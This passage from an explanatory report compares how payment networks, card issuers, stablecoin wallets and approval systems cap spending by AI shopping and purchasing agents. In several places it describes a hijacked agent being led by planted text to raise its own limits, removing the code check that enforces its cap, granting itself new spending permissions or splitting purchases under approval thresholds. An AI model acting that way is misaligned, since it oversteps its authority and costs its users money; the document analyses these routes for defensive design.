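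6. The agent gives the credentials to the merchant, which asks for authorization. Visa compares the merchant's request with the agent's.
7. The agent reports the result to Visa.

The limits are part of the instruction in step 3. The guide requires a maximum amount (`declineThreshold.amount`), a currency (`declineThreshold.currencyCode`), an expiry (`effectiveUntilTime`) and a written description. A merchant name (`preferredMerchantName`) and a quantity are optional. Visa calls this record a mandate in its field names, but the agent has only the record's ID number. Visa stores the record itself, so a dishonest agent can't present an altered or outdated copy.

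The two comparisons in steps 5 and 6 come from a product page where Visa still described the service as in development in January 2026. They protect against different failures. If the agent asks for $160, the request exceeds the studio's $150 limit. If the agent correctly asks for $140 but the merchant tries to charge $190, the charge doesn't match the agent's request.

The merchant is harder to check than the amount. The agent identifies the merchant by name and web address, but the charge arrives with an identifier from the merchant's bank. Visa acknowledged on the same page that it needed a way to link the two. Without one, it could confirm that a charge was $140 but not that the money was going to the merchant the agent named.

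An instruction that doesn't name a merchant leaves a further gap. In the guide's example, the merchant field is empty and the maximum is $10,000. A fraudulent shop could deceive an agent working under such an instruction into requesting credentials for that shop. The shop's charge would then match the agent's request, and both would be within the limit. If the instruction named a merchant, Visa could compare it with the shop in the request, though the word "preferred" leaves it unclear whether Visa would refuse a different one.

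Visa also relies on the agent's provider to check much of the customer's instruction. In one of the guide's examples, a customer asks for black running shoes in size 10.5, with good reviews, for no more than $150. The $150 limit has its own field, but the requirement for good reviews would have to go in the written description. The provider has to make sure that the shoes are the right ones and that the limit it sends to Visa is the one the customer gave.

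Limiting total spending may also be the provider's job. The guide has a field for how often a purchase recurs, such as weekly, but no separate field for a budget across several purchases. Nevermined, which provides payment software for agents, adds its own limits to Visa agent tokens: a maximum total over the life of the authorization, a maximum number of payments and an expiry date. If Nevermined's software fails to count a payment, the guide lists no field that would make Visa enforce the total instead.

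An agent can ask Visa to change the instruction, including its spending limit. The request must state how and when the user's identity was checked, and the result. The guide makes the data from that check optional when an agent changes the limit, but requires part of it when the agent cancels the purchase. One would expect the stricter rule to apply to raising the limit, since cancelling is safer. However, Visa says on its product page that users authenticate all their instructions, and the full service may be stricter than this guide, which began as a pilot release in September 2025.

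In step 7, CyberSource, a Visa company, has the agent tell the platform whether the payment succeeded. A hijacked agent could lie, but this is less of a concern because Visa can also learn of the charge from the merchant's authorization request, which passes through the card network.

### Mastercard Agent Pay

Mastercard also replaces the card number with an agent token. In its April 2025 launch announcement, Mastercard gave the example of a small textile company whose agent finds a foreign supplier, negotiates payment terms and pays with a token for a virtual corporate card.

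Eco, another payments company, gives the most detailed account of the steps, though Mastercard's announcements don't confirm all of it. According to Eco, the user first enrolls a card and gives the agent a spending ceiling, a list of merchant categories and an expiry date. Mastercard then creates a token tied to these rules. The agent presents the token at checkout, and Mastercard checks the rules before the payment is approved. Mastercard also scores the payment for fraud, using information such as the agent's identity and how recently the user gave consent.

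If Eco is right, the limits are part of the token from the start, whereas Visa's are part of an instruction the agent can add later. Such a token would suit a standing permission like "office supplies until December". But "spending ceiling" could mean either a cap on each transaction or a total budget.

In 2025, Mastercard was also developing a credential to check an agent's purchases by confirming the amount, merchant and product details. Verifiable Intent followed in March 2026, but PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reported that its integration into Agent Pay was still to come.

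Mastercard claims that Agent Pay "guarantees" that agents' payments match what users intend. The rules Eco lists can't guarantee this, since an agent could follow them all and still buy the wrong toner from an approved shop.

Providers that want to accept both networks' cards have to handle some differences. In *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a guide from Basis Theory, which stores card details for other businesses, users verify Visa and Mastercard cards through separate steps. Visa has since tried to simplify this with Intelligent Commerce Connect, which PYMNTS's *Visa Aims to Give Businesses Agentic Commerce On-Ramp* describes as a single connection through which agents can pay with Visa and other cards. It was in a pilot with selected partners in April 2026.

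### The Agentic Commerce Protocol's payment token

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets an agent pay a merchant with a delegated payment token. Stripe's version is the Shared Payment Token, which businesses can also use outside the protocol. The merchant charges the token, and the agent never needs the card number.

Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes how Link, Stripe's digital wallet for consumers, limits what an agent can spend. The agent asks for a token or a one-time card, and the user approves the request. Link can restrict either one by amount, currency and merchant. A token limited to $80 at a caterer would be of little use to a thief who wanted to buy a phone elsewhere.

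Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* requires the agent to give an amount and an explanation for every purchase. For a one-time card, the agent must also give the merchant's name and web address. It omits these for a Shared Payment Token because Link identifies the seller itself. With a token, a deceived agent can't give the wrong seller details, but it can still choose the wrong seller.

A business can also create a Shared Payment Token from a card it issues through Stripe. The payment must then stay within both the token's limits and the card's spending controls. If the token allows $80 but the card's monthly budget has only $50 left, an $80 charge should fail.

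Few merchants accept these tokens so far. Hill presents the one-time card as a way for agents to buy from merchants that have only an ordinary card form.

### Virtual cards for agents

A virtual card works wherever a merchant accepts cards online, because the agent can type in the number as a person would. But the merchant's form doesn't pass the user's instructions to the issuer, so the protection has to come from the card's limits, which differ considerably between companies.

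Ramp's *Agent Cards* are the most restrictive. For each purchase, the agent gets a new card number that works at one merchant, up to the amount requested. The number expires at the first authorization or after 12 hours. The money comes from a fund, a pool of company money with its own spending rules.

Mercury offers accounts and cards to businesses, and its *Agent cards* work more like an employee's company card. An agent can retrieve the number of a reusable card and spend up to a daily, weekly or monthly limit. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) dates the launch to the second week of August 2026.

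With Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*, a business can have a card canceled automatically after one payment or another set number of payments. Without that setting, the agent can keep using the card.

| | Stripe | Mercury | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Once, a set number of times, or repeatedly | Repeatedly | One authorization, within 12 hours |
| Spending limit | Per payment or per period | Per day, week or month | Amount requested for the purchase |
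| Default limit | $500 a day if the business sets none; $10,000 per authorization | None stated | A company-wide ceiling, which Ramp can raise on request |
| Merchants | Allowed or blocked categories and countries | Any online merchant that takes Mastercard, unless the company restricts it | One merchant per card; 13 blocked categories |
| Total across cards | One limit per cardholder | Sum of the limits on the agent's cards | Limit on the fund |

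PYMNTS reports that companies can choose which merchants and categories an agent may use with a Mercury card, but on its help page Mercury describes only spending limits and promises "more granular capabilities" in the future. A business that depends on merchant restrictions should test them before giving an agent the card.

A stolen reusable number is also easier to misuse. Mercury warns that once the agent has retrieved the card details, their safety depends on the agent and the company that runs its AI model. A thief with a Mercury number could spend the rest of the month's limit. A stolen Ramp number works at only one merchant, and not at all once the agent has used it.

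A card for a single transaction still leaves some risk of error and overspending, although Ramp claims it eliminates both. The agent can buy the wrong item or ask for too high an amount. It can also request another card for the next purchase, so the fund's limit is what caps total spending. Ten cards for $100 each would allow $1,000 if the fund permitted it.

The strict design also rules out some useful purchases. Ramp's agent cards can't pay for subscriptions, because those need a card that the merchant can charge again. They also don't support 3-D Secure, an extra check where the issuer asks the cardholder to confirm an online payment. This affects purchases in several markets, including the European Economic Area, the UK, India, Japan and Australia. Blocked categories include pharmacies, gambling and securities brokers.

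Stripe counts spending on a replaced card toward the new card's limit, so an agent that has spent $450 of a $500 monthly limit doesn't get another $500 by reporting the card lost.

### Who can raise the limit

If an agent can change its own limit, the limit won't stop an attacker who controls the agent. Mercury therefore lets only a human using its app create an agent card, change its limit or unfreeze it, and a business can't turn these protections off. Mason's *Vault API*, Mercury's announcement for developers, confirms that the software interface rejects such requests from agents.

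This limits the damage well, but Mercury slightly overstates the protection when it claims that an agent can never spend above its limit. The final charge can still exceed the authorized amount, and the limit resets each day, week or month.

Stripe lets the business decide who can change a card's limits. Anyone with the business's secret key can change them, and some accounts let agents create cards. Stripe suggests that businesses have agents monitor their own budgets and request an increase or block new purchases before the money runs out. A business that wants this should let the agent request an increase without giving it the key.

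According to Ramp's *Payments*, an agent connected to Ramp has no identity of its own and uses the funds and permissions of the person who connected it. An ordinary employee's agent may only be able to spend from existing funds. An administrator's agent might also be able to raise a fund's limit, though this is an inference from Ramp's permission rules. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, a product that connects agents to other companies' software, includes commands to create and update Ramp spending limits.

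Privacy.com, which provides virtual cards to consumers, takes the opposite approach to Mercury. Anthropic's *Privacy.com*, a listing of tools for its AI system Claude, includes commands to create cards, unpause them and update their spending limits. This is convenient for users who want to manage cards by talking to Claude, but if planted text persuaded the agent to raise a $100 limit to $1,000, the issuer would enforce the new limit.

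When a user changes the spending limit on an American Express virtual card, the running total resets to zero, so spending that month can exceed the new limit. In the company's example, a user who has spent $400 of a $500 monthly limit raises the limit to $1,000. The card then allows another $1,000, for a total of $1,400 that month. Raising the limit in several steps increases the effect. If the user raises it from $100 to $200 and then to $300, and the agent spends the full amount each time, the agent can spend $600 in a month under a final limit of $300.

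A user can also give an agent money that the card limits don't cover. Ramp, for example, offers early access to a wallet for x402 payments, which the user funds separately. Ramp warns that card and fund controls don't necessarily apply to this wallet. If the studio limits its agent's fund to $500 and puts $300 in the wallet, the agent can spend $800 in total.

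## How are limits enforced when agents pay with stablecoins?

Stablecoin payments have no card issuer to decline them, so a limit has to take effect either before the agent's wallet signs the transfer or in the program that holds the money. A blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep together) then records the transfer.

Stablecoin payments can also be much smaller than card payments. Stripe's *Machine payments* lists a $0.50 minimum for card payments made with a Shared Payment Token, while Circle supports stablecoin payments as small as $0.000001. Suppose the studio's agent uses an online service that charges $0.002 to label a photograph. Labeling 10,000 photographs would cost $20 at that price, but $5,000 if the agent made a separate card payment for each one at Stripe's minimum.

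### How x402 works

x402 takes its name from code 402, "Payment Required", one of the standard codes a web server can send in reply to a request. PayAI's *x402 Reference*, from a company that processes these payments, describes version 2. For one photograph, the process is:

1. The agent sends the photograph to the labelling service.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the price, the token, the blockchain, the address to pay and the time allowed.
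3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization for that payment, and the agent repeats its request with the authorization attached.
4. The server checks the signature, the wallet's balance, the amount and the time. It can leave this step and the transfer to a facilitator, a company such as PayAI.
5. The server or facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, and the server returns the labels with a receipt.

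The authorization specifies the payer, the payee, the exact amount, a start and end time, and a single-use random number. In PayAI's example, it is valid for 65 seconds. The server can't use an authorization for $0.002 to take $2, and it can't use the same one twice.

x402 leaves the rest to the wallet. The authorization has no field for a budget and, unlike an AP2 mandate, no record of what the user wanted. The server sets the price and can quote a different one for the next photograph. The random number also doesn't prevent a double payment after a lost reply, because the agent's second attempt can carry a new authorization.

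According to developer guidance from Base, a blockchain that carries x402 payments, any agent with a funded wallet can pay any x402 service without an account or human approval. The seller therefore knows nothing about the studio's limits.

### Ten thousand payments of $0.002

A payment of $0.002 is too small to exceed most limits. The table shows what the agent could spend on 10,000 requests under each of four limits, at the original price and after an increase to $0.05.

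| Only limit in force | Total at $0.002 | Total at $0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction cap of $0.05 | $20 | $500 |
| Approval threshold of $1 | $20 | $500 |
| At most 2,500 payments | $5 | $125 |
| Budget of $5 | $5 | $5 |

The transaction cap and the approval threshold never stop a payment. The count limit stops the agent after 2,500 requests, but their total cost depends on the price of each request. Only the budget caps the total cost. The studio would set a budget of $20 for the whole job. If a bug made the agent submit every photograph twice, the second 10,000 requests would fail.

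### Sessions in the Machine Payments Protocol

Recording 10,000 transfers separately is slow, and each can incur a fee. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Eco's *Stripe Machine Payments Protocol (MPP)* dates to 18 March 2026, can combine them in a session. MPP's *Sessions* describes four stages:

1. The agent's wallet deposits money, say $20, in a payment channel. This is a reserve on the Tempo blockchain for payments to one seller.
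2. The agent signs a voucher as it uses the service. The first is for $0.002, the second for $0.004, and so on. Each voucher states the total owed so far, so the server can't add them together.
3. From time to time, the server submits its highest voucher to the blockchain and collects the money.
4. When either side closes the channel, the server gets the amount on the highest voucher and the rest of the deposit returns to the wallet.

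If the agent stops after 6,000 photographs, the last voucher is for $12 and the studio gets $8 back. The server checks each voucher in microseconds, without using the blockchain. Stripe doesn't accept single stablecoin payments below one cent, but a session can charge less than that per request as long as each settlement is at least one cent.

The seller can't receive more than the deposit, even if a hijacked agent signs a voucher for the full $20 at once. However, MPP lets the client add money without closing the channel, so this limit is firm only if something outside the agent controls top-ups. The limit also covers only one seller, so an agent that opens ten channels with $20 in each has committed $200.

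Channels don't close automatically when the job ends. Unless the agent closes the channel, the unspent $8 stays locked until the channel expires or someone else closes it. Developers must also close channels from an older type of session before upgrading to version 0.13.0 of MPP's software, because the current sessions don't recognize those channels.

### A cap in the agent's own program

The agent's own program, the wallet provider's signing service, or a smart contract (a blockchain program that controls funds) can enforce a limit on total spending. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, also sorts designs by where they enforce spending authority.

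The agent's program is the easiest place to add a cap. Version 2 of x402 lets developers run their own code before each payment, and that code could add up the prices and stop paying at $20. MPP's software has a similar setting, `maxDeposit`, which caps the money the agent puts into a channel. As with AP2's checks, planted text can't change the result.

A cap in the program's code protects well against an agent stuck in a loop, but only weakly against a hijacked one. The developer can change the code, and so can anyone who takes over the computer. An agent that can edit files and run commands might remove the check that enforces the cap, or it may be able to pay without removing it. In one of MPP's example setups, the program has direct access to the wallet's private key, and other software that can read this key could sign payments without running the check.

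### A cap in the wallet provider's signing service

The provider can instead keep the private key and refuse to sign payments that break the user's rules. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched such a wallet on 11 February 2026. In *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Reppel and Nickerson (2026) list a limit on each transaction and a cap on each session, and promise that the language model never sees the key.

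Coinbase's *FAQ* gives example limits of $0.05 per payment and $5 per session. The user sets both in the wallet's own interface, and the agent can't change them. The *FAQ* doesn't explain when a session ends. If an agent could start a new session whenever it reached the $5 limit, that limit wouldn't cap its total spending.

Developers who want more detailed rules can use Coinbase's *Policy Engine* to restrict amounts, recipients and blockchains. It checks each request against a list of rules, applies the first one that matches, and rejects the request if none does. Coinbase's *EVM Policies* includes a sample rule with a limit of $100. The rules on amounts compare each request with a fixed figure without adding up earlier ones, so all 10,000 of the studio's payments would pass. The developer would need to track the budget outside the Policy Engine.

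The order of the rules also matters. In one of Coinbase's examples, the first rule accepts payments of up to 1 ether (a cryptocurrency) to any address, and the second accepts up to 2 ether to one named address. Payments of up to 1 ether can still go anywhere, because the first rule has already accepted them. A developer who wants to limit both the amount and the recipient has to put both conditions in the same rule.

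x402 creates a further trap. The wallet signs an authorization and someone else submits the transfer, so a rule that covers only transactions the wallet signs or sends may not apply. Coinbase has separate rules for signed data of this kind. They can check individual fields, which would include the amount, but one of its sample rules checks only which smart contract the data is for. A developer who copied that rule would approve the token and leave the amount unlimited.

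Circle does keep running totals. A user who sets limits on its agent wallet must choose four caps, and each can be no higher than the next:

per payment ≤ per day ≤ per week ≤ per month

Stablecoin Insider's *How to Set Spend Limits for an AI Agent USDC Wallet* (2026) suggests caps of $10 per transaction, $50 per day, $200 per week and $500 per month. An attacker who controlled the agent could take at most $50 in a day. The daily cap alone would permit $350 in a week, but the weekly cap lowers that to $200. Circle uses rolling windows, so the attacker can't spend two daily budgets around midnight. If the user sets no limits, the wallet can spend 100 USDC a month.

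Users can also list the addresses the agent may pay, or the ones it may not. Stablecoin Insider recommends a list of allowed addresses, because planted text can give the agent an address that nobody thought to block. For the photograph job, the list would need only the labelling service's address.

Circle emails a code to confirm each change to these rules. This keeps the decision with a human unless the agent can read that inbox, which is quite possible if it handles the studio's email. To change an existing limit, the user first removes it, which brings back the default of 100 USDC a month, and then sets the new one. A studio lowering its monthly cap from $20 to $10 would therefore briefly allow $100. Circle advises users to restore and check their rules before the agent resumes spending.

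Several routes avoid Circle's caps altogether:

- Its software can import a wallet from a private key, and the spending rules don't apply to imported wallets.
- A wallet can give another party an allowance, which is permission to withdraw tokens later. Circle counts the full allowance when the wallet grants it, but its rules don't cancel earlier allowances, and the other party can use those without going through Circle.
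- A user can have five agent wallets, each with its own limits. Under the default, five funded wallets could spend $500 a month.

To stop an agent in an emergency, Stablecoin Insider advises lowering its limits and then logging out. But Circle warns that logging out only deletes the login details from the computer and doesn't end the session on Circle's side. If a thief has copied those details, lowering the limits is the more useful step.

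Setting a monthly limit of 0 in FluxaPay's *Spend Limit (per agent)* removes the monthly limit rather than blocking spending. The company suggests relaxing limits as trust builds.

### A cap in a smart contract

A smart contract can enforce a cap without relying on the provider's servers. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* lets a user keep money in an account and sign a permission for a spender, such as an agent. The permission specifies the token, the amount and the period. If the user allows 20 USDC every seven days and the agent has taken 15, the contract will release at most 5 more in that period.

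The agent can't change this permission, and the user can revoke it. But the user's account can also grant new permissions, so an agent that controlled the account could raise its own limit. In Coinbase's sample code for servers, the same program that creates a permission can also spend under it, so an agent with that program's login details could presumably grant itself a larger amount. Coinbase also gives each permission a random value so that two with the same terms count separately. Two permissions for 20 USDC would therefore let the agent spend 40.

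The contract limits how much leaves the account, but not who finally receives it. According to a copy of Coinbase's developer notes on ecosyste.ms, the contract sends the tokens to the spender, in this case the agent. The agent can then pay anyone, unless its own wallet has a list of allowed recipients. Revoking the permission prevents further withdrawals but doesn't recover tokens the agent has already taken.

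Base explains that the contract resets the amount used to zero at the start of each period. The agent can therefore spend one full allowance just before a reset and another just after it, as with a calendar budget.

### Payments the agent has scheduled

The payments described so far leave the wallet as soon as they are approved. An agent that pays invoices may instead schedule payments for later, and a budget that counts only completed payments would overstate how much money is available.

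Dakota, a company that provides wallets and stablecoin payments to businesses, deals with this in Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)*. In its example, the agent has spent 4,500 in July and scheduled another 1,000, and Dakota reports that 14,500 remains. The monthly cap must therefore be 20,000:

remaining = cap − spent − scheduled = 20,000 − 4,500 − 1,000 = 14,500

Without the scheduled amount, the agent would see 15,500 available and might pay a new invoice for 15,000, bringing its spending to 19,500, which is within the cap. But when the scheduled 1,000 came due, the total would be 20,500 and Dakota would refuse the payment. The supplier would go unpaid, and nobody would have had a warning when the agent approved the larger invoice.

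Dakota counts each scheduled payment in the period when it is due, so a payment due in August doesn't reduce July's budget. An overdue payment counts in the current period. The mandate can cap both the amount and the number of payments, for each payee and for the agent as a whole. A payment can therefore be within the payee's limits but exceed the agent's, so the agent's software has to check both.

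Dakota makes the binding check when a payment is due, so the remaining amount it reports beforehand is not reserved. Two programs could each read a remaining amount of 14,500 and schedule a payment of 10,000, but one payment would later fail. If Dakota can't calculate the remaining amount, it shows a question mark and refuses the payment.

Dakota also keeps the running total when the user changes the cap, whereas changing the limit on an American Express virtual card resets it. If the user raises the cap from 20,000 to 25,000, the 5,500 already spent or scheduled still counts, leaving 19,500. A second authorized signer has to approve the change.

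### Why the balance matters more

Without chargebacks, buyers depend on the seller for refunds. Coinbase tells users to contact the seller about refunds for x402 payments, and Stripe gives sellers a way to issue them, but a fraudulent seller has no reason to.

The studio therefore has to decide first how much it can afford to lose, and the simplest safeguard is to put no more than that in the agent's wallet. The wallet balance is F in the exposure formula, the funds the agent can reach. With $20 in the wallet, the studio can lose at most $20, even if the budget has a bug, a thief steals the key or someone uses an old allowance. This works only if the studio keeps its other money in an account that the agent has no permission to draw on.

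Stablecoin Insider's guide treats spending rules as the main control and the balance as secondary. In its example, a wallet holds $500 and has a cap of $50 a day. The cap is the tighter limit while it works, but a thief who gets around it can take the full $500. The guide also advises keeping the balance small until the caps have proved reliable, which is sounder, and there is little reason to raise the balance even then.

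An agent with a small balance stops when the money runs out, perhaps in the middle of a job. The studio could have a program refill the wallet automatically, but five refills of $20 would raise the possible loss from $20 to $120. The refills then need their own budget, which the agent must not be able to change.

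## When does a human have to approve a payment?

The studio could have an employee approve each $20 refill of the agent's wallet instead of refilling it automatically. The agent would have to wait whenever the wallet ran out, but it couldn't get more money without somebody's consent.

Some payment systems require human approval for every purchase. Others require it only in certain cases, mainly when the amount is above a threshold, the payee is new, the budget has run out, or the payment looks unusual.

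### Approving every purchase

Stripe's Link wallet for agents launched in April 2026 with the strictest of these rules. A purchase takes four steps, according to Hill:

1. The user gives the agent access to their Link wallet.
2. When the agent finds something to buy, it sends Link a spend request that explains the purchase.
3. Link notifies the user, who reviews the request on the web or in a phone app.
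4. If the user approves, Link gives the agent a one-time card or a payment token.

The agent has nothing to pay with until step 4, so it can't buy anything without asking. This is much safer than telling the agent to ask first, because planted text could make it ignore that instruction.

But the agent writes the explanation, so a hijacked one could describe a gift card as office supplies. The amount is harder to misstate because Link can restrict the card or token to the sum the user approved.

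At launch, users couldn't turn the approval step off. Stripe planned to let them set spending limits and choose when an agent could act alone.

Approving every payment is reasonable for a few purchases a week, but not for very small payments. If the studio spent five seconds approving each of its 10,000 photograph labels, it would need almost 14 hours to approve $20 of spending. Approving the $20 budget once would make more sense.

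### Walmart's Agent Profiles

On 21 October 2026, Walmart announced Agent Profiles in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, along with new terms for AI agents and the Agent Gateway, through which outside agents can order from Walmart. Each agent gets its own profile in the customer's account, which keeps its purchases separate from the customer's own. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, customers can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy without approval up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. They can delete the profile at any time.

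Walmart promised to launch the profiles within a month, and in November Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves* reported that the company had started introducing them. etailment's *Walmart* (2026) dates the first purchases by Muse, Meta's AI agent, to 23 November. Walmart's press release followed a day later, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026). But the Gateway is still a beta that customers can join only by invitation, and Walmart can suspend access at any time.

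Customers set up the profile and its limit when the first product goes into the cart. The agent pays with a card already saved in the Walmart account and can't add or change a card. Inside the Gateway, the agent can complete a purchase alone if it follows the customer's rules, though Walmart may still ask for approval. According to etailment, Walmart requires a human to approve every purchase an agent makes outside the Gateway. Walmart can apply that rule only if it recognizes the shopper as an agent.

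A reporter tried shopping with Muse for the Tom's Guide article *Walmart now lets Meta Muse AI do your Black Friday shopping*. Muse paused to show the products before buying, and the article says shoppers will still have to approve the purchase. The reporter may have chosen a setting that requires approval, so the trial doesn't show how often Muse buys without it.

It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each purchase or to the total. Suppose a customer sets it at $100 and the agent places three orders of $90. If the limit applies to each purchase, the agent can spend all $270 without asking. If it applies to the total, the second order needs approval. Digiday describes an agent that can spend "up to that amount" without seeking approval each time, which fits a total slightly better. But a total would also need a period or a reset rule, and the article mentions neither. Until Walmart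 clarifies this, it is safer to assume that the limit applies to each purchase.

### A $3,800 invoice and a $50,000 invoice

Companies often need different rules for routine and exceptional payments. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), who run ChainIT, describe the company's design for this in *Provable Authority*. In their example, the finance director of a fictional firm, Acme, lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud-service vendors. The agent can spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month.

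The agent first receives a $3,800 invoice from an established vendor. The invoice is within both limits, so nobody has to approve the payment. The system reserves $3,800 of the monthly budget and issues a credential that works once, for that exact payment.

Later, the agent prepares a $50,000 payment to a new vendor. The amount is ten times its transaction cap, and the vendor isn't on its approved list. The agent can't make the payment itself, but it may send the proposal to a human. The finance director can approve payments of up to $100,000, but this one also needs a second approver because it is above $25,000.

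Both people approve a hash of the payment's details, including the amount, the payee and the destination account. If a fraudster changed the bank account after the first approval, the hash would no longer match and both would have to approve again.

The approval doesn't change the agent's standing limits, so its next payment faces the same $5,000 cap and $25,000 monthly budget. The $50,000 appears not to count against that budget, because the two people approved it under their own authority. If the agent had otherwise spent only the $3,800, it would still have $21,200 for the month. The director might later raise the limits because of a run of good proposals, but that would be a separate decision.

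Without this separate route, Acme would have to raise the agent's transaction cap to $50,000 and its monthly budget to at least $53,800 to let the payment through. If nobody lowered the limits afterwards, the agent could spend more than twice as much each month without human approval.

The example illustrates ChainIT's design but includes no data on how it performed for a customer. Blackburn and colleagues also acknowledge that an approver can be deceived about what an invoice is for. Two people who read the same convincing fake invoice may both approve it.

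### What finance departments do

Many firms already use a control like Acme's second approver. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), 57% of surveyed chief financial officers said they require two approvals or a callback for outgoing payments. In a callback, an employee contacts the supplier to confirm the payment details. If an agent prepared the payment, the employee should take the phone number from the company's own records, since a hijacked agent could supply a fraudster's number.

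The survey is only a rough guide to how firms will treat agents. The question was about outgoing payments in general. The 57% combines two different controls, so it doesn't show how many firms require two approvals. Finance chiefs reported what they require, which may differ from what employees do when an invoice is urgent. The article's highlights don't give the number of people surveyed.

A separate study in the same article found that 61% of firms reserved real-time identity checks for high-value or high-risk payments. An approval threshold similarly concentrates the strictest checks on the payments that could cost a firm most.

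### New payees and unusual payments

ChainIT's design requires a human to approve a new payee or a changed destination, even for a small payment, because the amount doesn't show whether the right company is receiving the money. It also requires approval for irreversible payment methods, which presumably include most stablecoin transfers.

Switching to a new supplier can require human approval even if it would save money. PYMNTS gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent finds a cheaper quote from a different seller, the original approval doesn't cover that purchase.

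Unusual payments are harder to define. ChainIT sorts payments into three risk tiers, using factors such as the payee's history, the amount, whether the payment can be reversed and whether the agent is behaving abnormally. The tier determines how strict the checks must be, such as whether the system needs live information about the payee or can use a stored copy. The company decides separately whether to allow, hold or review the payment, so a payment in the highest tier doesn't automatically go to a human. For example, if a regular vendor's name resembles one on a sanctions list, the system holds the payment until someone resolves the match.

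Requiring approval when a payment's vendor or amount is unusual for the agent can catch a suspicious $200 payment that a $5,000 threshold would miss. But it is harder for users to predict which payments they will have to approve, and an attacker who keeps to the agent's usual vendors and amounts may not trigger a review.

### When the budget runs out

When the budget runs out, a system can refuse further payments or ask a human to approve them. In one of ChainIT's examples, $5,000 of the monthly budget remains, so the system accepts one $4,000 request and rejects a second.

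*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a system, still under construction, that checks an agent's actions against permissions the user has signed. Each permission either lets an action proceed automatically, requires a human to confirm it, or forbids it. A permission can also have a quota, such as a maximum total payment. Once the agent has used up the quota, that permission no longer applies, and the system refuses any further payment unless another permission covers it.

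A user could combine two permissions so that the system asks instead of refusing. Suppose the first allows automatic payments of up to $100 each, with a quota of $300. The second allows payments of up to $500 each if a human confirms them. The system checks for an automatic permission first, so its published rule would give these results:

| Payment | Automatic quota | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | Available | Goes through automatically |
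| $300 | Available | Needs confirmation |
| $80 | Used up | Needs confirmation |
| $600 | Either | Fails |

The agent can make small purchases without approval until they add up to $300, and then a human has to approve. A payment of more than $500 fails even if someone is available to approve it, so the user would have to sign a new permission first.

### The cost of asking too often

A low threshold gives the user more control but also more requests to read. Suppose the studio's agent makes 200 payments a month. Of these, 150 are for $20 or less and total $1,500. Another 40 are for over $20 and up to $100, and total $2,000. The remaining 10 are larger and total $3,000.

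| Payments that need approval | Requests per month | Spending a human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | $6,500 |
| Above $20 | 50 | $5,000 |
| Above $100 | 10 | $3,000 |

Lowering the threshold from $100 to $20 adds 40 approval requests and covers another $2,000 in payments. Requiring approval for every payment adds 150 more requests and covers the last $1,500.

The additional requests can also make employees review large payments less carefully. An employee who has approved 150 harmless purchases of about $10 may press "approve" without reading when a fraudulent $900 payment arrives. With a threshold of $100, that payment would be one of about ten requests that month, and the employee would have more reason to check it.

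How quickly this happens with agents' payments has to be measured. Racioppi warns that oversight is "oversight in name only" if operators bypass it. He plans to record how long people take to confirm requests and how often they abandon them, but has no results yet. These measures would show whether approval is slow or annoying, but not whether people notice bad payments. A quick approval could mean that the employee didn't read the request or that the payment was obviously fine. To tell the difference, researchers could insert fraudulent requests among the genuine ones and count how many people reject them.

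The wording of the approval request may matter too. Racioppi's design shows the approver the proposed payment next to the permission that triggered the request. An employee can then see that a payment is above the $100 automatic limit and know what to check, without having to work it out from only a payee and an "approve" button.

### Dividing a large purchase

An approval threshold should be combined with a budget. If Acme had only the $5,000 threshold, the agent could split a $50,000 purchase from an approved vendor into ten payments of $5,000, and nobody would have to approve any of them.

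An attacker might do this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident. A supplier that ships an order in ten parts may send ten invoices.

Acme's monthly budget prevents most of this. The first five payments use up the $25,000, so the agent can't make the sixth without approval. Acme can also raise the approval threshold to reduce the number of requests, because the budget still limits the total the agent can spend alone.

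A calendar budget would still let the agent spend $25,000 just before the monthly reset and another $25,000 just after it, so a rolling window is safer here too.

Acme could also add up recent payments to the same supplier and compare the total with the threshold. A second $5,000 payment within a week would then count as $10,000 and need approval. This would catch ten invoices from one supplier but not ten purchases from ten approved suppliers, so Acme would still need the overall budget.

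## What can go wrong while every payment stays within its limit?

Acme's budget stops its agent from spending more than $25,000 a month, but it can't show whether the company needed what the agent bought. A limit prevents an error only if the error breaks the limit's rule. Otherwise, it only reduces the possible loss.

Suppose the studio lets its agent spend up to $150 per payment and $500 a month on toner, which normally costs $70 a cartridge.

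| Error | Example | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment too large | A $900 printer | The transaction cap stops it |
| Wrong item | Two cartridges that don't fit, for $140 | It passes, but the loss can't exceed $150 |
| Wrong seller | $140 to a shop that never delivers | It passes, unless a list of allowed payees leaves the shop out |
| Duplicate | A second $140 payment for the same order | It passes; the budget stops the fourth such payment |
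| Inflated price | $150 for one cartridge | It passes, with an overcharge of $80 |
| Too many purchases | Seven cartridges in a month when the studio needs two | All seven pass, for a total of $490 |

Tighter limits reduce these losses. With a cap of $75 and one cartridge per order, a seller could overcharge by at most $5. But no cap on the amount would prevent the agent from buying the wrong cartridge.

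### Buying the wrong thing

In November 2026, Visa published a benchmark of 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks. The customer doesn't state every requirement at first, so the model has to ask, and it should buy nothing if no product is suitable. The Paypers' *Visa launches benchmark for AI shopping agents* describes a television task in which the model had to find out the customer's budget, which formats the set must support, and what the customer needed for family videos and games. Of these requirements, a spending limit could enforce only the budget.

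The models failed 42.8% of runs, and 54% of those failures, about 23% of all runs, still ended in a purchase. Some of these purchases may have suited the customer by luck, because a run also counted as a failure if the model bought something before uncovering all the requirements.

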